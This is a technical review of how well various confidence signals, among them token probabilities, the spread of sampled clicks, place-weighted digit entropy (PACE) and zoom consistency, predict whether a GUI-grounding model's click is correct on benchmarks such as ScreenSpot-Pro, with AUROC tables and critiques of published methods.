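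Results for other models suggest that the baseline would have been hard to beat. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 confidence signals, not including zoom consistency, on four open models that predicted each click once. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the best signal based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.873 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.804 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 0.780 for both UI-TARS-1.5-7B and POINTS-GUI-G-8B.

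These figures somewhat overstate how well token probabilities work, since each is the best of several such scores for that model. The four models were also right on only 27% to 58% of the tasks, and a weak model may make many errors that are easy to detect. The easier ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark, where the same models were right 88% to 96% of the time, might allow a fairer comparison with KV-Ground. The best token scores there had AUROCs between 0.664 and 0.741, which is still better than zoom consistency's 0.600 but about level with the 0.718 for the shift in screen coordinates.

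Li and colleagues have since tested the entropy of coordinate digits on ScreenSpot-Pro itself, though again not with KV-Ground or Qwen3.5-27B.

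## What does the spread of repeated clicks show?

Zoom consistency compares only two clicks. A model that samples its answers can click many times on the same screenshot, and if the clicks land all over the screen, most of them must be wrong. Clicks that land close together are weaker evidence that the model is right, because it can click the same wrong button repeatedly. In tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, measures of spread have mostly had AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.83, compared with about 0.60 for zoom consistency. However, they take more computation, since the methods below run the model between 3 and 64 times for each click.

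### Why exact matching fails

Sample agreement relies on exact matches, which are rare among clicks. Suppose five sampled clicks are (502, 310), (504, 309), (501, 312), (503, 310) and (502, 308). All five could be on the same button, but no two are identical, so exact matching gives an agreement of 0.2, the same score as for five clicks scattered across the program.

Averaging the clicks doesn't work well either, because the average of clicks on two buttons can fall outside both. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of combining GTA1-7B's predictions from several views of each screenshot. Averaging the coordinates gave 46.6% accuracy, below the 49.8% for a single prediction on the full screenshot. Picking one of the predictions at random gave 55.7%, and taking the centre of the largest cluster gave 61.7%.

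The simplest fix is to count nearby clicks as the same answer. Kumar and colleagues sampled five clicks per task and grouped those within 50 pixels of each other. Their scores include the number of groups and the share of samples within 50 pixels of the click the model makes without sampling. The table shows the AUROCs on ScreenSpot-Pro.

| Model | Number of groups | Share near the final click |
|---|---|---|
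| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.795 | 0.823 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.702 | 0.735 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.684 | 0.731 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.733 | 0.732 |

The share of samples near the final click does better than the number of groups for five of the six models, probably because it concerns the click the program would carry out. If four samples land on one button and one lands on another, there are two groups whichever button the final click is on, but the share is higher if the final click is on the first button. Both scores also work for the last three models in the table, whose providers don't give users token probabilities.

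A radius of 50 pixels is generous for ScreenSpot-Pro's small targets, so clicks on two neighbouring icons can count as agreement.

### Voting on a grid

GUI-RC (region consistency) replaces the radius with overlapping areas. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency*, sample 64 predictions at a temperature of 0.5. Some models predict a box around the target, and each of these boxes casts one vote for every pixel inside it. If a model predicts a point, GUI-RC first expands it into a square 50 pixels wide. The number of votes for the pixel at (x, y) is therefore

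v(x, y) = number of predicted regions that contain (x, y)

GUI-RC predicts the largest connected area of the screen in which every pixel has the highest vote count, and clicks the centre of that area.

Voting helped most with models that predict boxes. On ScreenSpot-Pro, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 19.8% to 24.0%, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which predicts points, only went from 40.9% to 41.2%. InternVL3-8B fell slightly, from 13.3% to 12.5%. On the easier ScreenSpot-v2, gains across eight models ranged from zero to 2.75 percentage points. Du and colleagues think boxes benefit more because a box shows the area the model predicts, while the square drawn around a point is a guess. They also found that 64 samples are more than necessary. With eight, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 82.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, compared with 82.6% with 64 and 80.1% without voting.

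The highest vote count divided by the number of samples would make a natural confidence signal. If 48 of 64 regions overlap at the winning pixels, the signal is 0.75. Du and colleagues report only accuracy, so they don't show how well this number predicts a correct click. The accuracy gains are a poor guide to it, because voting changes the answer only when the most popular area differs from the model's ordinary click. If the ordinary click is usually in the most popular area, voting improves accuracy little, but the vote count could still separate easy tasks from hard ones. UI-TARS-1.5-7B seems to be such a case. Voting raised its accuracy by 0.3 points, yet the number of groups among its samples had an AUROC of 0.813 in the tests by Kumar and colleagues.

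### From ten clicks to one uncertainty score

SafeGround was designed to score confidence from the start. Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, sample ten clicks at a temperature of 1 and process them as follows:

1. Divide the screenshot into patches 14 pixels wide, and calculate the share of the clicks in each patch.
2. Discard every patch whose share is no more than 0.3 times the largest share.
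3. Join the remaining patches into regions wherever they have a side in common.
4. Give each region a score S equal to the average share of its patches, and sort the regions so that S₁ is the highest score.
5. Divide each score by the sum of all the scores to get p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1.

Three measures then describe how divided the clicks are among the M regions. Higher values mean more uncertainty.

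gap between the top two: U_TA = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁

entropy: U_IE = −(1 / log M) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

lack of concentration: U_CD = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

(The published gap formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. With only one region, the gap measure is 1 − S₁ or 0.1, whichever is larger.) The combined score is a weighted sum with the same weights for every model:

U = 0.6 U_CD + 0.2 U_IE + 0.2 U_TA

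Suppose seven of the ten clicks fall in one patch, on a "Save" button, and three fall in another, on "Save as". The shares are 0.7 and 0.3. The cut-off is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so both patches survive, and each forms its own region. The gap measure is 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43. The entropy is 0.611/0.693 = 0.88, and the lack of concentration is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42. The combined uncertainty is

0.6 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.43 ≈ 0.51

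The same calculation gives the score for other splits, assuming that each group of clicks fits in one patch and that no two patches touch. The entropy of a single region counts as zero.

| How the ten clicks fall | Regions kept | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 0.02 |
| 9 and 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 8 and 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 and 3 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0.70 |
| All apart | 10 | 0.94 |

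Moving one click from the larger group to the smaller one raises the uncertainty from 0.04 to 0.51, because the smaller group then passes the cut-off. The uncertainty also depends on where the patch borders fall. If a border splits the seven "Save" clicks into four and three, their region's score is the average of 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.35, and the uncertainty rises from 0.51 to 0.67 although the clicks have hardly moved.

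The score also describes the ten samples as a group, not any particular click. In the SafeGround experiments, the click being judged is drawn at random from the ten. If nine clicks land together and one lands elsewhere, the stray click is drawn a tenth of the time and gets the same very low uncertainty as the others.

Despite these quirks, SafeGround did well on ScreenSpot-Pro. Wang and colleagues compared it with one baseline, the average probability of the tokens in the output:

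| Model | AUROC, average token probability | AUROC, SafeGround |
|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.698 | 0.753 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.802 |
| GTA1-7B | 0.611 | 0.634 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | – | 0.779 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | – | 0.816 |

The two GUI-Actor models have no baseline because they choose a location through attention instead of writing coordinates as text. For the other four, SafeGround improves the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05, a modest gain for ten runs. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve improves for three of the four, though by only 0.002 for Holo1.5-7B, and falls slightly for GTA1-7B, from 0.552 to 0.551. The average token probability is also a fairly weak baseline, and in a later test by Li and colleagues, SafeGround performed worse than the entropy of the coordinate digits.

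No single measure was best for every model. The gap between the top two regions was the strongest single measure for GTA1-7B, at 0.623. For GUI-Actor-2VL-7B, that gap ranked clicks slightly worse than chance (0.484), while lack of concentration reached 0.789. For Holo1.5-7B, lack of concentration alone did as well as the combination.

The score is good enough for deciding when to ask a stronger model for help. On a test portion of ScreenSpot-Pro, Holo1.5-7B alone hit 52.4% of the targets and Gemini 3 Pro alone hit 53.3%. The pair hit 58.7% when Wang and colleagues passed only Holo1.5-7B's uncertain clicks to Gemini. They fitted the uncertainty threshold on labelled examples to limit errors among the clicks they kept from Holo1.5-7B.

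Spread may be even better at showing how far a click missed. Kumar and colleagues calculated SafeGround's scores from eleven clicks: five ordinary samples, three with the instruction reworded and three with the image altered. For five combinations of model and benchmark, they report how well their signals ranked wrong clicks by distance from the target. In four of the five, one of SafeGround's scores did best.

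### Zooming only when the samples disagree

*UI-Zoomer* uses repeated predictions to decide whether a second look is worthwhile. The system samples eight boxes at a temperature of 0.9 and measures how much each pair overlaps. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over all pairs, it is

C = [1 / (N(N − 1))] Σ IoU(bᵢ, bⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

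This measure adapts to the size of the predicted target, unlike a fixed radius in pixels. Two same-sized boxes offset horizontally by 20 pixels have an IoU of 1/3 if they are 40 pixels wide and 0.90 if they are 400 pixels wide.

The system adds C to the average length-normalised token probability of the eight outputs. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. If the sum is above a threshold, the system accepts the box that overlaps well with the most others. Otherwise it zooms in on a crop whose size depends on the spread of the samples. To set that size, it drops the two boxes furthest from the median position, then adds the variance of the remaining centres to a term for the size of the boxes. Half the crop's width is the square root of this total multiplied by a constant, and the crop is always at least 512 pixels wide. The model then makes one greedy prediction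 on the crop.

This raised UI-Venus-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.0% to 61.8%. The developers also tested each half of the gate separately with the same model:

| Signal used by the gate | Accuracy, threshold 0.6 | Accuracy, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap alone | 53.90% | 60.81% |
| Token confidence alone | 50.22% | 61.10% |
| Both added | 57.56% | 61.80% |

These numbers are the accuracy of the whole system after zooming, which depends on how often the gate sends a task to the zoom stage and on whether it picks the right tasks. A useless signal could still score well by sending every task to the zoom stage, so the numbers don't establish that consistency and token probabilities are about equally good or that they work best together.

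That appears to have happened at the threshold of 1.0. Neither signal can exceed 1 on its own, so under the published rule neither gate could skip the zoom. Both rows then describe the same system, and the 0.29-point difference between them, about five tasks, would be sampling noise. Only the sum of the two signals could skip the zoom, and it scored 0.7 points higher than the better single signal.

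The results at 0.6 are harder to explain. Token confidence alone scored 50.22%, almost the same as without zooming, so nearly every task presumably passed the threshold and skipped zooming. The sum exceeds 0.6 whenever token confidence does, so at least as many tasks should have passed and the score should also have been about 50%, but it was 57.56%. Perhaps the experiment scaled the signals differently from the formula. Determining which signal predicts correctness better would take an AUROC for each, not just the scores in this table.

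The gate is useful in practice. On ScreenSpot-v2, zooming on nearly every task almost doubled the running time and made accuracy worse than with direct prediction, while a moderate threshold raised accuracy. But the developers tuned the threshold and the crop constant separately for each pair of model and benchmark, so a new user would need labelled examples to tune them.

### Agreement between different crops

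A system can vary the image instead of repeating the same question. After finding that a thin border could move a click by hundreds of pixels, Zhang and colleagues built MVP, which combines predictions from several crops. It uses the model's attention to find the parts of the screenshot most relevant to the instruction, cuts out four areas of 1280 by 720 pixels around them, and doubles their width and height. The model predicts a click on each crop and on the full screenshot. MVP then groups clicks that lie within 14 pixels of a group's centre and uses the centre of the largest group as the final click. If groups tie, it chooses the one whose crops contain more of the image tokens with the highest attention.

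In the supplement to the paper, Zhang and colleagues compared this with repeated sampling at the same number of runs, using GTA1-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro:

| Five predictions from | At least one correct | Accuracy of the combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same screenshot, at a temperature of 1 | 52.4% | 49.8% |
| The full screenshot and four crops | 70.2% | 61.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from enlarging the right part of the screen rather than from agreement between predictions. A single prediction on the most promising crop scored 58.0%, and grouping added another 3.7 points.

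Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the size of the largest group predicts a correct click, but some evidence comes from the clicks that MVP changed. With Qwen3-VL-8B, MVP corrected 209 wrong clicks and made 46 right ones wrong. In 23 of those 46, the predictions were too scattered to form a clear group, so a confidence signal based on agreement would have flagged them. In 16, none of the crops contained the target. In the other seven, most of the views agreed on the same wrong point. The 46 cases are less than a tenth of the roughly 550 clicks that MVP got wrong. The model also got the rest wrong without MVP, so those seem more likely to include clicks that consistently land on the wrong item.

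Adding more crops doesn't solve this. With ten crops, at least one prediction was correct in 73.0% of tasks, but GTA1-7B's final accuracy fell to 60.6%. Zhang and colleagues observed that the clicks kept landing near the same few positions.

### Extra runs and samples that barely differ

GUI-RC makes 64 predictions per task, SafeGround ten, UI-Zoomer eight plus another if it zooms, and MVP three or five. Running time can grow more slowly than the number of predictions, because software can process them together. On one graphics card, GTA1-7B took 1.12 seconds for a single prediction, 1.85 with two crops and 2.26 with four. As with zoom consistency, the signal adds no computation only if the system already makes the extra predictions to choose its click.

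Extra runs are wasted if they all give the same answer. If a model gives one click a probability of 0.98, ten samples will be identical 82% of the time. At 0.999, they will be identical 99% of the time. The samples usually look the same either way, although a model at 0.98 is 20 times as likely to click elsewhere as one at 0.999.

GTA1-7B seems to be close to this situation. The share of tasks with at least one correct click was only 2.6 percentage points higher with five samples than with a single prediction, and SafeGround's AUROC was lower for GTA1-7B than for the other five models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reveal less about highly deterministic models. Training can also make a model more deterministic. After Du and colleagues trained models to agree with their own consensus, they had to double the sampling temperature to get enough variety for voting.

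SafeGround's AUROC for Holo1.5-3B rose with temperature, from 0.682 at 0.3 to 0.722 at 0.5, 0.758 at 0.7 and 0.806 at 1. Average token probability also scored 0.758 in the main comparison, so SafeGround's advantage for this model depends on a temperature above 0.7.

Sampling can also fail for other reasons. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the number of groups among Qwen2.5-VL-72B's clicks had an AUROC of 0.505 on ScreenSpot-Pro, about chance, although the best sampling scores for the same model were between 0.73 and 0.78 on three other benchmarks. Identical samples are an unlikely explanation, because another score, which uses the probabilities of the sampled outputs, was also at chance (0.501). That score would still be informative if every sample matched the ordinary click, whose probability had an AUROC of 0.804. A fault in the recorded samples seems more likely than a real property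 of the model. In the same test, the spread of clicks was informative when they altered the colours, added noise or compressed the screenshot, with an AUROC of 0.735.

Where token probabilities are available, a program can see the difference between 0.98 and 0.999 directly, without drawing any samples.

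## Do the probabilities of coordinate digits predict correct clicks better?

Digit probabilities predict correct clicks better than internal consistency does for most of the open models in published tests. Li and colleagues built a score from the entropies of the coordinate digits' probabilities, which the model computes anyway when it writes the click. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this score had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 for three models. SafeGround, which needs ten more runs per click, had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 on the same clicks. However, the digit score depends on how a model writes its coordinates, and nobody seems to have tested it on the clicks that Kim and Chelikavada used for zoom consistency.

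### What a whole-response average hides

A model asked to locate a button usually writes other text along with the coordinates. In *Learning from Reliable Negatives*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL for a line of JSON (a structured text format) containing the coordinates and a label for the target. The brackets and field names hardly change between responses, so the model gives them probabilities close to 1. On ScreenSpot-v2, 78.1% of the tokens outside the coordinates had a probability above 0.9, while 71.5% of the coordinate tokens had a probability below 0.6.

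Suppose a response has 24 formatting tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and six coordinate digits with probabilities of 0.5. The average is 0.89, although the model was very unsure where to click. MAI-UI-8B's average was 0.939 at 49.4% accuracy, probably for much the same reason.

This inflates the average but doesn't necessarily make the ranking worse. If the six digits had probabilities of 0.9 instead, the average would be 0.97, so the more certain click would still score higher. Tokens with constant probabilities bring the scores closer together without changing their order. The ranking gets worse when the other tokens' probabilities vary for reasons unrelated to the position, such as the wording of the label, or when responses differ in length.

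Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters when a program has to choose between several answers to the same task. The model wrote eight answers at a temperature of 1, and the program kept one of them:

| Rule for choosing the answer | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|
| At random | 67.0% |
| Highest average probability, whole response | 71.7% |
| Lowest entropy, coordinate tokens | 77.4% |
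| Most other clicks nearby | 79.6% |
| Highest average probability, coordinate tokens | 80.7% |

Probability works better than entropy in this task because the entropy at the first digit is identical in all eight answers if they begin with the same text, and only the probability of the digit that the model drew can tell them apart. This reason does not apply when comparing greedy clicks on different tasks, where the model always writes the most probable digit and entropy adds information about the other digits.

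### Weighting digits by place

On a scale from 0 to 1000, changing 502 to 602 moves the click 100 times as far as changing it to 503. A click at the centre of a target 26 units wide, about the ScreenSpot-Pro average, can slip by several units and still hit it, but an error of one in the hundreds digit always misses. Li and colleagues call this place-value asymmetry. Their score, place-aware coordinate entropy (PACE), weights the entropy of each digit by its place value:

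PACE = −Σ vₖ^α H(pₖ) / Σ vₖ^α

H(pₖ) is the token entropy at digit k, and vₖ is the digit's place value: 100, 10 or 1. The sums run over the digits of both coordinates, and the minus sign makes a higher score mean more confidence. The exponent α controls how much a digit's weight depends on its place value. At α = 0, every digit counts equally, and the score is called coordinate entropy. Li and colleagues recommend α = 1, which gives the hundreds digits 90% of the weight, the tens 9% and the units 1%.

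They illustrate the difference with two clicks that EvoCUA-8B made in Stata, a statistics program. They give the entropies of the hundreds and units digits and the plain averages, from which the tens values can be calculated. The table leaves out the minus sign, so higher values mean more uncertainty.

| | Correct click | Wrong click |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit | 0.19 | 2.06 |
| Tens digit (implied) | 1.75 | 0.43 |
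| Units digit | 2.29 | 0.27 |
| Average with equal weights | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| Average with place weights | 0.35 | 1.90 |

The last row comes from

(100 × 0.19 + 10 × 1.75 + 1 × 2.29) / 111 ≈ 0.35

(100 × 2.06 + 10 × 0.43 + 1 × 0.27) / 111 ≈ 1.90

Weighting the digits equally makes the correct click look more doubtful than the wrong one. The correct click's units digit was almost a random choice among ten (the maximum entropy for ten digits is 2.30), but this affected only the exact spot within the right area. For the wrong click, the uncertainty was about which part of the screen to choose. When asked, the model gave both clicks a 0.98 probability of being correct, so its answers wouldn't have distinguished them.

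Entropy still doesn't measure how far apart the candidate digits are, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A hundreds digit split evenly between 4 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 1 and 9. The first split is sometimes harmless. If a button runs from 490 to 510 and the model splits its probability evenly between 498 and 503, both points hit, but the entropy of the hundreds digit is 0.69. That alone gives the coordinate a weighted average of 0.62, which is worse than the 0.35 for the correct click above. A randomly placed target 26 units wide straddles a multiple of 100 about a quarter of the time.

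An earlier score was supposed to take the order of the digits into account. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, proposed the Peak Sharpness Score, which should be high when the values for the ten digits fall away smoothly on both sides of a peak. But the formula averages the slopes on each side, and the intermediate values cancel out. Unless the peak is at 0 or 9, what remains is

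score = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉)/2)

where m is the value at the peak and v₀ and v₉ are the values for the digits 0 and 9. For a peak at 5, a strong rival at 6 therefore affects the score exactly as much as one at 8. The separate formula for peaks at 0 and 9 causes another problem. If the values run from 0 to 1, a model that is completely certain of a 5 scores 1, and one that is completely certain of a 9 scores 0.22.

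### Thirteen signals on the same clicks

Li and colleagues compared PACE with 12 other signals on ScreenSpot-Pro. Every signal judged the same greedy click, and the sampled clicks served only to measure uncertainty. These are the AUROCs for the main ones:

| Signal | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating from 1 to 10 | 0.395 | 0.423 | 0.463 |
| P(True), the probability of answering that the click is correct | 0.435 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
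| SafeGround, entropy of ten clicks | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.810 |
| SafeGround, combined score | 0.704 | 0.683 | 0.802 |
| Mean token probability, whole response | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Mean entropy, whole response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Mean token probability, coordinate digits | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.850 |
| Coordinate entropy, equal weights | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

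The place weights account for only part of PACE's lead. Averaged over the three models, the whole-response mean probability has an AUROC of 0.768. Ignoring the formatting tokens and keeping only the coordinate digits raises this to 0.805, which is almost half of the total improvement. Replacing probability with entropy raises it to 0.827, and adding the place weights raises it to 0.849.

MAI-UI-8B's average confidence is far above its accuracy, yet its whole-response entropy ranks clicks slightly better than its coordinate entropy does when all digits have equal weight. Coordinate entropy ranks them better only when the digits are weighted by place.

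(The comparison also includes a signal called the Peak Sharpness Score, with AUROCs of 0.826, 0.718 and 0.824. Li and colleagues define it as the gap between the two highest values at each digit, which isn't the published formula, so these figures don't tell us how well the original works.)

Self-reported confidence was unreliable. Ratings from 1 to 10 ranked clicks worse than chance for all three models, while P(True) was useful for two of them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, found that both token probabilities and self-reports overstated accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro across several models. They trained a model to report better confidence, so their signal isn't training-free. But in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, a training-free self-report was the best available signal for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ScreenSpot-Pro,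 with an AUROC of 0.856.

The PACE results seem to come from an easier subset of the benchmark. For a model with accuracy p, the area under a perfect accuracy-rejection curve is p(1 − ln p). The published maximum of 0.879 for EvoCUA-8B therefore implies an accuracy of about 55%, but the model's reported accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro is 35.2%. For MAI-UI-8B, the published maximum of 0.912 implies about 61%, compared with a reported 49.4%.

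Excluded clicks would explain the difference. Li and colleagues say their main evaluation uses only outputs with exactly three digit tokens for each coordinate, which excludes a click at (640, 35) and any other click in the top or left tenth of the screen. Every signal in the table was presumably tested on the same subset, so the comparison between them is fair, but the AUROCs may not hold for the whole screen.

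### Which digits matter

The hundreds digit does most of the work. Averaged over the models, the entropy of the units digit alone has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the tens and 0.82 for the hundreds. Li and colleagues then tried other weights on their three main models:

| Weights for hundreds, tens and units | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hundreds only | 0.847 |
| Fitted to labelled clicks: 0.71, 0.28, 0.01 | 0.851 |
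| PACE: 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.851 |

Using only the hundreds digit lowered the mean AUROC by just 0.004, and fitted weights were no better than the fixed ones. The mean AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its maximum for any α from 0.3 to 2, but assigning the weights to the wrong digit places lowered it by more than 0.04.

Lower digits are more useful when the click is already in the right area. In 619 EvoCUA-8B tasks, the click and the centre of the target were in the same block of 100 units. For these tasks, the tens digit had an AUROC of 0.812, the units digit 0.801 and the hundreds digit 0.746. A program can't switch to different weights for such cases, because it doesn't have the target's location.

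PACE is therefore best at catching large errors. Li and colleagues split the wrong clicks by distance and compared each group with all the correct clicks:

| Model | Errors under 50 pixels: equal weights | Errors under 50 pixels: PACE | Errors of 150 pixels or more: equal weights | Errors of 150 pixels or more: PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.811 | 0.876 |
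| UGround-V1-7B | 0.802 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.950 |

For two of the three models, place weights make small errors harder to detect. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own score. On the ScreenSpot benchmark, it averaged 0.59 for ShowUI-2B's correct clicks, 0.54 for its near misses and 0.40 for its other errors. The difference between correct clicks and near misses wasn't statistically significant, so a click just beside the right icon has digit probabilities much like those of a correct click. A near miss may be harmless if it lands on empty space, but in a dense toolbar it can press the neighbouring button.

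### Eight models and an easier benchmark

Li and colleagues also compared PACE against equal weighting on eight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. PACE did better on both benchmarks for all eight, by an average of 0.019 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.066 on ScreenSpot-v2. The gains are less certain for individual models, because two of the six confidence intervals calculated for the three main models on these benchmarks include zero.

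PACE did worse on the easier benchmark, with an average AUROC of about 0.75 on ScreenSpot-v2 compared with 0.84 on ScreenSpot-Pro. For MAI-UI-8B, it fell from 0.790 to 0.596, no better than zoom consistency in its first test. MAI-UI-8B hits 94.5% of the targets on ScreenSpot-v2, so perhaps in its remaining errors it confidently picks the wrong item. This is a concern for using PACE with today's best models, which make few errors even on ScreenSpot-Pro.

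Users mostly care how well a confidence threshold works. If EvoCUA-8B abstains on the half of its ScreenSpot-Pro clicks with the lowest PACE, it avoids 78.6% of its wrong clicks, and 81.0% of the clicks it carries out are correct. Two older models were often wrong on their most confident clicks despite a good AUROC. UI-TARS-7B-SFT has an AUROC of 0.822, but only 46.0% of its most confident 5% of clicks were correct, compared with 56.2% of its most confident 10%. The figures for UI-TARS-7B-DPO were 40.5% and 55.4%. These groups contain only a few dozen clicks each, but a program that acts only when the model is most confident would do badly with either model.

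Other research supports the link between digit probabilities and correct clicks. In *AutoFocus*, Yao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) computed separate perplexities for the horizontal and vertical coordinates. Wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro had higher perplexity than correct ones for Qwen2.5-VL, UI-Venus and GTA1. AutoFocus uses the two values to make its zoomed crops wider or taller, depending on which coordinate the model is less certain about. But to decide whether to zoom, it draws a marker on the screenshot and asks the model whether the marker is on the target. Yao and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the perplexities, so it's unclear whether they would have worked better than the marker check for that decision.

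### When digits have no fixed place value

PACE needs each digit to be a separate token with a fixed meaning on the screen, and many models write coordinates differently. CogAgent-9B merges several digits into one token, so PACE can't be computed for it. Qwen2.5-VL-32B writes pixel positions whose scale changes with the screenshot, and place weights lowered its AUROC by 0.012 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.025 on ScreenSpot-v2. Li and colleagues recommend equal weights in both cases.

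Aguvis-7B, which writes coordinates as fractions between 0 and 1, has conflicting results on ScreenSpot-Pro. Place weights give a gain of 0.001 in the comparison of eight models but a loss of 0.006 in a separate table on coordinate formats. The claim that PACE beat equal weights for all eight models on that benchmark holds only if the first figure is right.

The digit weights may need adjusting even for fixed coordinates. Li and colleagues tested UI-TARS-1.5 on 4,916 clicks from Android phones with a screen of 924 by 2100 pixels. The thousands digit gives little information about the target on such a screen, but the standard formula gives it 90% of the weight. The standard formula still improved on equal weights by 0.020. Ignoring the thousands digit and giving most of the weight to the hundreds digit raised the gain to 0.061.

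### Why SafeGround won its own test

SafeGround's combined score beat the average token probability in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but did worse than it for all three models in the later test. The two results don't conflict, because no model appears in both main comparisons. In the later test, average token probability was one of the weaker token scores.

The studies also differ in which click is judged, with Wang and colleagues drawing one at random from the ten samples and Li and colleagues using the greedy click. The random draw probably helps SafeGround in its own test. If six of ten samples hit the target and four land elsewhere, a random sample is wrong 40% of the time, so the spread directly reflects the risk. The greedy click may well hit the target, and the same spread would then be a false alarm.

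But the choice of click can't be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues also judged greedy clicks. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, one of SafeGround's four models, agreement among samples beat the best of their token scores by 0.045. Token scores did better by 0.050 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 0.120 for POINTS-GUI-G-8B. Their tests predate PACE, which might have changed the result for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

The best signal therefore depends partly on the model. Kumar and colleagues ranked their signals separately for each open model and benchmark, and the average correlation between two such rankings was 0.705. The average correlation between rankings for open and closed models was only 0.08. Results for open models are a poor guide to choosing a signal for GPT or Claude, even among signals that don't need token probabilities.

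### PACE and zoom consistency

PACE's AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90 are much higher than the 0.60 for zoom consistency, but the two sets of results come from different models and pipelines. Kim and Chelikavada judged the final click of a two-step pipeline, and their main model was right 80% of the time. Li and colleagues judged single predictions from less accurate models, apparently on a subset of the tasks. No published study seems to have computed both signals for the same clicks. The closest is *UI-Zoomer*, which plots accuracy against token confidence and against the overlap of sampled boxes. Accuracy rises with both, but the paper gives no AUROC for either, and box overlap is a different measure from zoom consistency.

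A fair test would have to account for a problem PACE has with zoomed crops, which neither paper discusses. If the first click is accurate, the target appears at the centre of the crop, around (500, 500), where the hundreds digit changes from 4 to 5. With a crop half as wide and half as high as the screen, an average target would extend from about 474 to 526. A model could then split its probability between 4 and 5 even if every likely point was inside the target, and PACE would give the click low confidence. After an inaccurate first click, the target is often away from this boundary, so PACE could wrongly give these cases higher confidence.

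Computing PACE on the first prediction avoids this, but then the score applies to the click that the pipeline discards. Another option is to shift the crop slightly so that the first click appears at (550, 550). An average target would then run from about 524 to 576, so the hundreds digit would be 5 throughout.

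## Can confidence scores be compared between models without calibration?

PACE and the other digit scores rank the clicks of one model. A system that runs two models must also choose between their clicks when they land in different places. Kim and Chelikavada argue that zoom consistency suits this job because its distances, unlike log-probabilities, are directly comparable between models. Their own experiment gives this claim little support. Distances have the same unit in every model, but the same distance can come with very different error rates in different models.

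### The case for distances

Kim and Chelikavada argue that log-probabilities are hard to compare between models because models differ in the number of tokens they use for the same coordinates, in temperature, and in vocabulary size. They conclude that each model needs its own calibration function, fitted on labelled data. Zoom consistency (c), by contrast, is a distance on a grid that both models share, regardless of how each one splits its text into tokens.

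The distances are comparable only if both pipelines use the same crop ratio r. A first click that misses by 50 units gives a c of 100 when r is 0.5 and 200 when r is 0.25.

The objections to log-probabilities are correct, but most of the problems can be fixed. Suppose two models each give the number 502 a probability of 0.8, but one writes it as a single token and the other as three. The length-normalised probability is 0.80 for the first model and 0.93 (the cube root of 0.8) for the second. This difference comes from averaging over tokens, and using the sequence probability, which is 0.8 for both models, avoids it. Computing every probability at a temperature of 1 removes differences caused by temperature settings. Vocabulary size mainly affects entropy, and calculating entropy over only the ten digits corrects for this.

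What remains is that some models are more overconfident than others. Switching to distances doesn't solve this.

### A shared unit without a shared meaning

A model that always answers (500, 500) would be useless, but its c would be 0 on every task because its first click would be the middle of the screen and its second the middle of the crop. A program that picks the model with the lower c would almost always pick this one.

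Real models can cause a milder version of the same mistake. KV-Ground-8B was right on 76.4% of its clicks with a c between 80 and 150. Suppose a weaker model is right on only 70% of its clicks with a c below 30. If KV-Ground has a c of 100 and the weaker model has a c of 20, the program takes the weaker model's click, even though KV-Ground's click is more likely to be right.

Even for one model, similar distances between the clicks before and after zooming can correspond to different error rates on different benchmarks. In Phoulady and Phoulady's tests, when zooming barely moved Qwen3.6-27B's click, the click was wrong more than twice as often on UI-Vision as on OSWorld-G-Refined.

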